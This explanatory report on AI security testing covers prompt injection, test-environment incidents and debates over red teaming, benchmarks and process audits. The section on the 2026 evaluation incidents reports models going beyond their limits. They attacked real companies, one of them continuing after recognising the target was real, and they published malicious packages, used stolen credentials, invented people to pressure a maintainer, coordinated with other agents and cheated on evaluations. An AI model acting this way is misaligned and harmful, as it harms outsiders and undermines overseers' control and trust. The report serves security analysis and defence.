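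Whether a low attack success rate is acceptable depends on the number of users as well as the harm each success does. Suppose 0.05% of malicious emails succeed, each success makes one user lose their mailbox, and every user receives one such email. A firm with 200 employees has about a 10% chance of losing a mailbox, and it might accept that risk for a very useful assistant. A supplier with a million users should expect 500 of them to lose their mailboxes.

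A company can assume the model is compromised for some actions and rely on its resistance for others. Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions into three levels. Reading low-risk data needs only a basic check, changing the user's own files may need a quick confirmation, and anything irreversible or externally visible needs the full checks and stronger approval. The mail assistant could then sort messages and draft replies freely, but ordinary code would keep it away from password-reset links and hold any message to an outsider until the employee approved it.

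Such checks can also expose an attack in progress. Attackers usually have to refine their text over several attempts, so David C advises companies to log failed tool calls and respond to them before an attempt succeeds.

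## When systems under test reached outsiders: the 2026 evaluation incidents

In 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations while taking tests of their hacking skill. No stranger had given the models instructions, so this was a different problem from the one CaMeL addresses, where a stranger's instructions steer an assistant.

On 21 July, OpenAI reported that several of its models had escaped a closed test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

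### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation, with three organisations affected in total. The six runs used test environments from Irregular, a security firm that works for several developers. Each was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

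The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to gain further access. The model had at first written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system date was in 2026.

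An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when its reasoning identified the target as real.

Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks plant malicious code in software that others install.

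Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate must have been higher in the misconfigured environments, but Anthropic gives no separate count of runs there, so these figures don't give the chance that a model with an open connection will attack an outsider.

### One fault, several developers

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to Meta's statement, quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a model internet access, and the model exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service.

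On 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during a test that Irregular ran in May. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, saying that Google made sure the three companies knew. According to Adkins, Gemini mistook the websites for ones within the scope of the test. Google says that Gemini stopped by itself each time. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a generous view of the checks, since Gemini stopped only after it had entered the companies' systems.

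OpenAI also had a separate case with Irregular. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue in one evaluation scenario. Anthropic counted three different fictional scenarios, so Irregular may be referring to a setup those scenarios shared. Either way, these disclosures are not independent evidence of how often test environments leak. They do show that more than one developer's models have attacked outsiders.

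### The UK institute's 122 runs

AISI had its own incident in late July, over a connection it had left open deliberately. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked two cyber ranges, simulated networks built for such exercises. In ten of these runs, or about 8%, an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
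|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **122** | **10 (8%)** | **19** |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

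The runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and it left accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belong to a single line of activity, so the 8% is weak evidence of how often a fresh run would go wrong.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, mainly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block hacking in the public versions. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. The prompt can't be the whole cause, because agents in some other runs had everything they needed for the intended solution and still departed from it. AISI can't yet say whether or when the agent recognised that it was dealing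 with real people.

These incidents don't show how often similar activity occurs in ordinary products, which run with the classifiers on. AISI knows of no clear sign of it outside tests, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the incidents. The company has published no test of that claim, but it is plausible because the conduct looks so much like hacking.

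The other conditions are common in deployments. Many agents have internet access, work for hours without supervision and get tasks they cannot complete. Suppose the shop's refund tool rejects a valid refund. An assistant that keeps looking for another way might pay the customer through someone else's order, if the code allowed it, and a classifier trained to spot hacking would be unlikely to flag this. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who warns more broadly that separately deployed personal agents connected by email, Slack and shared documents have the ingredients a worm needs.

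### What the threat models got wrong

Irregular's customers wrongly assumed that the test environment was isolated. In Anthropic's case, the model was also told in the prompt that it had no internet access, which gave it a reason to treat every system it found as part of the exercise. The false belief therefore weakened both possible barriers between the model and the public, the network and the model's own restraint.

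The testers also assumed the model would stay within scope, but they had barely defined the scope. Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. AISI says explicit limits had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. Yet on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action in its tests, AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking outsiders, but it was evidence that these models would solve tasks in unintended ways.

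The third assumption was that an attack starts with an outside attacker. Conventional threat models cover what outsiders could do to the system, but in these incidents the attacks began inside the test and harmed outsiders, including a security company that had nothing to do with the scenario. A test environment therefore creates security risks of its own, and some of them fall on people who never agreed to the test.

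US agencies now call such events "SI control incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes their guidance of 16 October, which covers cases where agents take significant "uninstructed" actions that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Anthropic's cases do not fit this definition neatly, because the operator had told the model to break into something but had not said what was off limits.

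### Only a configuration error?

Many people close to these events attribute them to ordinary mistakes. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that the details of the Google case point to human error. Irregular says the Meta incident did not involve a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and says checking every path to the internet beforehand could have prevented them or made them less likely.

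This view is largely right about how the models got out of Irregular's environments. An engineer can check in minutes whether a machine can reach an outside address. The clash of names was also avoidable, because internet standards reserve endings such as ".test" that can never belong to a real company. A model might, however, recognise a target with such a name as fake. Such accidents are not inevitable. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 31 August that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

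Ordinary practice didn't catch the fault for months. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but neither the company nor Irregular knew of the open connection until the review in late July. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either. AISI did better. Its general security monitoring raised an alarm and staff stopped every run within an hour, though the activity had already been going on since 25 July.

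A configuration error explains why the models could reach outsiders, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after its reasoning had identified a real company. It also fits AISI's case poorly, because AISI had opened the connection on purpose.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, blames badly built sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted software) and describes a scale for comparing them, which rates the strength of each layer of protection from 0 to 4. A control that the software inside can ignore scores 1, and one that the operating system's core enforces irreversibly scores 3. On that scale, an instruction to stay off the internet would score 1 at best, and the statement that there is no internet would score 0, because it restricts nothing.

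### A threat model for the test

Before a penetration test begins, the testers should analyse their own set-up as they would the client's product. They can draw trust boundaries around the attacking model, the practice targets, their own network and the public internet, and ask what could cross each one. The same applies when people attack an ordinary deployment. If the shop's testers send the live assistant a malicious email and the attack works, the assistant may write to real customers. An attacking model that helps the testers also needs limits.

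Human testers can follow the agreed scope, but a model may need code to enforce it. The US guidance recommends a strict list of permitted addresses, with all necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. The list alone may not be enough, because AISI's agents did much of their damage on GitHub, which many testers would permit because it hosts the tools they need. The gateway would have to allow downloads from such a site and block posts to it.

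The guidance also suggests canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches something outside its bounds. It recommends that operators confirm that the monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents after an incident. All ten of its practices are voluntary.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026), AISI says it has since tightened its control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. It has resumed most of its testing. Its new rules require staff to justify internet access and add a check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

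A client can't inspect all of this, so SC Media's commentary proposes three additions to testing contracts. The tester would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, the network rules actually in force, and the model and its safeguards. It would have to warn clients of any serious fault in an environment they had used, even if the fault was found in someone else's test. Clients could also ask whether their own past runs had used the faulty version. Irregular told the affected developers about the fault in its environment in late July, more than two months after the Gemini test, and a client with run records could have checked that day whether its runs were affected.

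### Harm that nobody injected

A worst-case analysis covers harm that a model causes without an attacker, but the analyst can still choose the wrong protections. A rule that withdraws an assistant's tools once it reads a stranger's email does nothing if the harmful plan comes from the model itself. CaMeL has a similar gap because it relies on the privileged model to turn the user's request into a reasonable plan. Its policies on individual tool calls would still apply, as would any other permission limit that doesn't depend on what the model has read.

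The analyst must also count harm to outsiders. For a mail assistant, the obvious things to list as at risk are the employee's messages and accounts. But an agent with an open internet connection can harm anyone whose systems it can reach, limited only by its skill. Testers measuring hacking skill don't yet know that limit, so they can't rely on it to keep the worst case small.

Injection tests don't measure this risk either, because every attempt in them begins with an attacker's text. Testers would need runs without an attacker, in which the agent gets a legitimate task that is very difficult or that a broken tool makes impossible. Ordinary code would record every action outside the agent's remit. For the shop, a run could include a genuine customer with a valid claim and a refund tool that always returns an error. The runs should take place in a full simulation, as AISI's tests of GPT-6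 Astra did, so that an agent that exceeds its remit reaches only simulated people.

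## Judging the process instead of the score: the "No Security Meter for AI" proposal

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a donor-funded research group, doubts that any set of tests can measure how secure an AI system is. *No Security Meter for AI*, which BIML published in May 2026, makes this case and recommends that organisations manage the risk by finding and applying good assurance processes, meaning the steps a company takes while it designs and builds a system. Gary McGraw, one of the paper's four authors, has written eight books on software security and helped create a well-known method of auditing it.

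### A gauge that only shows trouble

McGraw made a similar argument about ordinary software in *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, a 2006 magazine article. He wrote that penetration testing has limited power, especially for software. In the announcement of the new paper, BIML (2026) quotes him saying that the scale of a "badness-ometer" "tops out at 'who knows?'", meaning that the gauge can show that a product is in trouble but never that it is safe.

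He also objects that companies often order the tests when the product is finished and give the consultants a small, fixed amount of time. McGraw (2017) calls this a "too-little, too-late" attempt to add security at the end of development. He writes that fixing the few holes the consultants find makes everybody feel better but may not make the system more secure.

How much a clean result proves depends on how likely the testers are to find a weakness. Suppose the managers of the shop with the refund assistant think there is a 50% chance that the assistant has a serious weakness. If the testers would find such a weakness only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the managers' estimate to 47%. If they would find it 90% of the time, the estimate falls to 9%, a reduction well worth paying for. In *ddj*, a reply to McGraw on a mailing list, Nash (2006) made a similar point without the numbers.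 He granted that testers can't try every attack, but argued that the best testers keep up with the latest methods, so the attacks they try are quite relevant.

The managers rarely know which kind of testers they have hired. They could find out by planting ten weaknesses in a copy of the assistant and counting how many the testers report. The count would probably overstate the testers' skill, since people plant the weaknesses they already know about.

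The security writer Bruce Schneier calls BIML's paper a "good report" in *On AI Security* (2026). But in an older essay, *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, he rejects both the view that penetration testing is a waste of money and the view that it is indispensable.

### Why a benchmark is no better

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. BIML considers benchmark scores even worse than penetration tests as a measure of security. Publishing a benchmark can spoil it, because the tasks and answers may end up in the training data of the next models. Benchmarks also tend to measure narrow performance instead of general ability. Agents can also cheat, and BIML cites UC Berkeley researchers who showed that eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited for near-perfect scores without completing a single task.

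BIML's deeper objection is that security is a property of the whole system. Two shops could use the same model, with the same benchmark score, and still differ greatly in how secure they are because only one caps refunds in ordinary code.

Many security benchmarks also measure how well a model does security work rather than how secure it is. Katie McMahon, who co-wrote the paper, says that being good at security tasks and being secure are "completely different problems". McGraw drew the same distinction at a meeting of standards groups that Goldman (2026) describes in *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount*. The 2026 test incidents illustrate the distinction, because Claude Mythos 5 was skilled enough to get malicious code onto outsiders' systems and used that skill where it should not have.

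Some researchers would rather repair the benchmarks. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026), which grew out of a workshop in April, identifies three classes of weakness in benchmarks for agents that do security work. It proposes countermeasures and suggests that future benchmarks could evolve along with the threats. These changes would help against leaked answers and cheating, but even a perfect benchmark of this kind would measure only hacking skill.

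BIML goes too far, though, when it says in its announcement that none of the existing tools for measuring AI security work. AgentDojo and Gray Swan's collections of attacks do measure how well a model with tools resists injection, and they can show that one model resists a given set of attacks better than another. BIML accepts benchmarks for comparing models on specific tasks, provided nobody treats the scores as security ratings. The injection rates in developers' system cards can support such comparisons but little more.

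### From 1998 to an audited process

BIML compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998. The industry was preoccupied with penetration testing and buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold and an attacker uses the excess to take control. BIML says most security people today talk about red teaming and prompt injection.

In the years after 1998, software engineers stopped relying only on attacks from outside. They began to analyse source code and to examine designs for flaws that no single line of code would reveal, a practice BIML calls architectural risk analysis. Eventually they also began to compare how whole organisations work, and McGraw, Sammy Migues and Brian Chess created the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) in 2008 for this purpose. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption*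 (2025) explains that outside assessors record which of 128 security activities a company has adopted. The activities fall into 12 practices, one of which is penetration testing, so judging the process does not mean giving up penetration tests.

The comparison fails for language models when it comes to reading source code. A programmer can read Copilot's link filter and see which form of link it misses, but nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights and find what determines whether it follows instructions in an email. BIML therefore wants research into observing what happens inside models, instead of only probing them from outside. Until that research succeeds, companies can review only the code around the model.

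McGraw is nevertheless optimistic. He told the Washington meeting that the security field had coped with such a change before, when banks realised they had become software companies.

### Eighty-one risks and a black box

BIML's 2024 analysis of language models is an example of the method. It builds on *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), which listed 78 risks in a generic machine-learning system. The analysts divide the system into components, such as the training data and the model's inputs, and work out what could go wrong in each one and in the system as a whole, without running any attacks. They identified 81 risks for language models and picked out the ten they considered most important.

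The security company Duo reported that "recursive pollution" is at the top of the list. Models produce bad output, the output ends up in the data developers collect for training, and later models learn from it.

The shop could have the same problem on a small scale. Suppose the assistant writes a summary of each conversation into the customer's record and reads the record when the customer next writes. One customer falsely claims that a manager has promised her free returns for life. The assistant notes the promise, and when she writes again next month, it treats the note as fact. Testers who start every attack in a new conversation with a clean record would miss this, but an analyst would see the loop in a diagram of the design.

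BIML intends the list as a baseline and says that securing a particular system requires examining its engineering and design. Companies that buy a model can't fully do this, and 23 of the 81 risks arise because the model is a black box to its users. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) explains that users know little about how suppliers collected and cleaned the training data, and that developers usually check it only superficially because there is so much of it. McGraw thinks suppliers have made decisions about these risks without telling anyone how.

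A buyer who can't inspect the model can still use a worst-case analysis, because the analyst doesn't need to know which of the 23 risks are real. The analysis may lead to stricter limits than a well-made model needs, in which case the supplier's secrecy leaves the buyer with a less capable product.

In the new paper, BIML says the most concrete step organisations can take now is to control where training data comes from and keep it intact, because a model's behaviour depends on the data it learned from. This is good advice for developers and for firms that train a bought model further on their own records, but it is less useful to other buyers. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, in which the hostile text arrived by email long after training ended.

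### What counts as a failure?

Hackers have criticised red teaming for a different reason. In February 2025 the organisers of DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference, published their first "Hackers' Almanack" with the University of Chicago. According to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* (2025), Sven Cattell, who helps run the conference's AI Village, argues in it that red teaming, which many governments recommend, doesn't account for the "unknown unknowns" of AI models. The Almanack also describes testing as inadequate without a proper specification of what the model is meant to do.

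AISI ran into this difficulty in its July incident, when its staff had to decide afterwards which of the agents' actions had been out of bounds. Attacks on real people are easy to judge, but milder actions are harder. If the shop's assistant offers an angry customer a 5% discount, a tester can't say whether that is a fault or good service until the shop has decided whether it wants such discounts.

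The shop can at least write a partial specification for its deployment. For example, it could require that the assistant never pays anyone except the buyer, never refunds more than the price and never reveals another customer's order. Testers can check the first two requirements against the payment log. The third is harder to check because they would have to search the assistant's replies, and the assistant might reveal an address in a paraphrase.

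This partial specification addresses the complaint about missing documentation better than the one about unknown unknowns. If the shop never imagined that its assistant might threaten a customer, it will not have forbidden threats. The testers may still come across one, provided they have time to explore as well as a list of rules to check.

### The case for testing

Microsoft makes the best-documented case for such exploration. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (January 2025) describes what the company's red team learned from attacking more than 100 of its products. Some weaknesses were in the models. One model that accepted images was easier to manipulate through text placed on an image than through text typed into the prompt. Others had little to do with AI. In a video-processing application, the team exploited an outdated software component to make the server send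 requests on an attacker's behalf.

The team agrees with BIML that red teaming isn't benchmarking, because a benchmark measures harms already defined, while people who attack a finished product can discover new ones. But it has a higher opinion than McGraw of what repeated testing can achieve. It recommends several rounds of breaking and fixing, and says that securing an AI system will never be complete because technical advances alone can't guarantee safety. It aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

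Apostol Vassilev, who supervises AI security research at NIST, described the same goal at the Washington meeting. Goldman reports that Vassilev thinks no finite set of guardrails stops every hostile prompt. He wants companies to keep looking for new attacks, update their defences and prepare to recover quickly, until finding another exploit becomes difficult and expensive.

The shop can work out roughly what this would take. If an undeserved refund is worth £40 and one malicious email in 200 succeeds, each email earns the attacker 20p on average. If each email costs 1p to send, the attack is profitable as long as more than one in 4,000 succeeds. Training or filtering might push the success rate below that, but ordinary code that allows refunds only on real, paid orders would raise the attacker's costs much further, since the attacker would have to buy something first.

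Defences that only make a model harder to fool can add disappointingly little to an attacker's effort. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini, even the best filter raised the attacker's median effort to only a few dozen queries, which are cheap.

An auditor can combine tests with a review of the process. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that active attacks form a core part of any audit of security or misuse risks, because creativity and realism matter more than fixed checklists. It notes that outside testers can find critical vulnerabilities that even highly qualified in-house teams have missed, but says their work should add to a company's own security work, not replace it. Such an auditor would not accept only answers about procedures, or a yearly outside test with no security work in between.

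### Does a good process prevent breaches?

A process audit is more useful than a test score only if companies with good processes end up with safer products. The evidence for that is thin, even for ordinary software. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps*, a 2021 review of research on building security into fast software development, found that very few studies had validated security metrics empirically. It mentions BSIMM as a tool companies use to compare themselves with other companies.

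BSIMM was never meant to supply this evidence. On his page about *BSIMM*, McGraw describes it as a study of what companies do, not a how-to guide. An activity that 80% of the companies perform may still be useless. The assessors also record only whether a company has adopted each activity. *Establishing a Baseline*, which borrows BSIMM's method to study how firms protect themselves against attacks through their software suppliers, uses five levels of adoption instead.

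A study that followed companies and counted their breaches would be hard to do well. If 10% of companies with a poor process suffer a breach each year and a good process halves that figure, researchers would need to follow about 430 companies of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Even then, better monitoring could hide the benefit. If 5% of the companies with a good process are breached and notice 80% of the breaches, while 10% of the others are breached and notice 40%, both groups will report breaches at the same rate of 4%. The comparison could also overstate the benefit, because companies that can afford a good process can also afford better engineers, who may be what keeps intruders out.

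BIML seems to recognise the gap for AI, since one of its priorities is to identify which assurance activities, applied to which parts of a machine-learning system, "reliably reduce risk". McGraw also has a stake in the argument because he co-created the model that concludes BIML's account of how software security matured. That doesn't make the account wrong, though companies should treat his proposal as promising but unproven.

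Some individual steps can be checked directly, which gives stronger evidence than any count of breaches. For example, a programmer can verify that the refund cap in the shop's code works. A training course or a quarterly review meeting may well help, but its effect on the product is indirect and can't be checked in this way. An audit of the process should therefore give more credit for limits that the auditor can verify in the product than for activities that merely took place.

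### Reporting what nobody tested

The OWASP AI Exchange's testing guide counts areas that testers did not cover as findings, and the report has to state them. Readers can then see how much of the deployment a clean result applies to and are less likely to read too much into it.

For the shop's assistant, that part of a report might look like this:

| Untested area | Reason | What could go wrong | What the shop does before launch |
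|---|---|---|---|
| Attachments | The test version could not open them | A PDF instructs the assistant to issue a refund | Switches attachments off |
| Emails in languages other than English | None of the testers spoke another language | Attacks that fail in English succeed in another language | Passes these emails to staff |
| Notes kept between conversations | The testers had no time left | A false note affects later decisions | Deletes the notes after each conversation |

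Each entry needs someone responsible for it, just as a successful attack would. The analyst can judge its severity by assuming the worst, because there is no test result to go by. The shop may then knowingly accept the risk.

The rule might have helped with Comet. If the auditors had not covered screenshots in April 2025, listing them as untested would have warned Perplexity months before Brave hid instructions in an image. But the rule can't help with an area that nobody thought of, because auditors can only list untested areas that are in their threat model.

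The law leaves much of this judgement to developers. Under the EU AI Act, companies that supply high-risk AI systems will have to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand to suit the system's purpose. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must carry out and document adversarial testing. The Act sets no attack success rate that counts as a pass. A supplier could choose a threshold of one successful attack in a hundred or one in a million, so reviewers have to examine the choice of threshold as well as the result.
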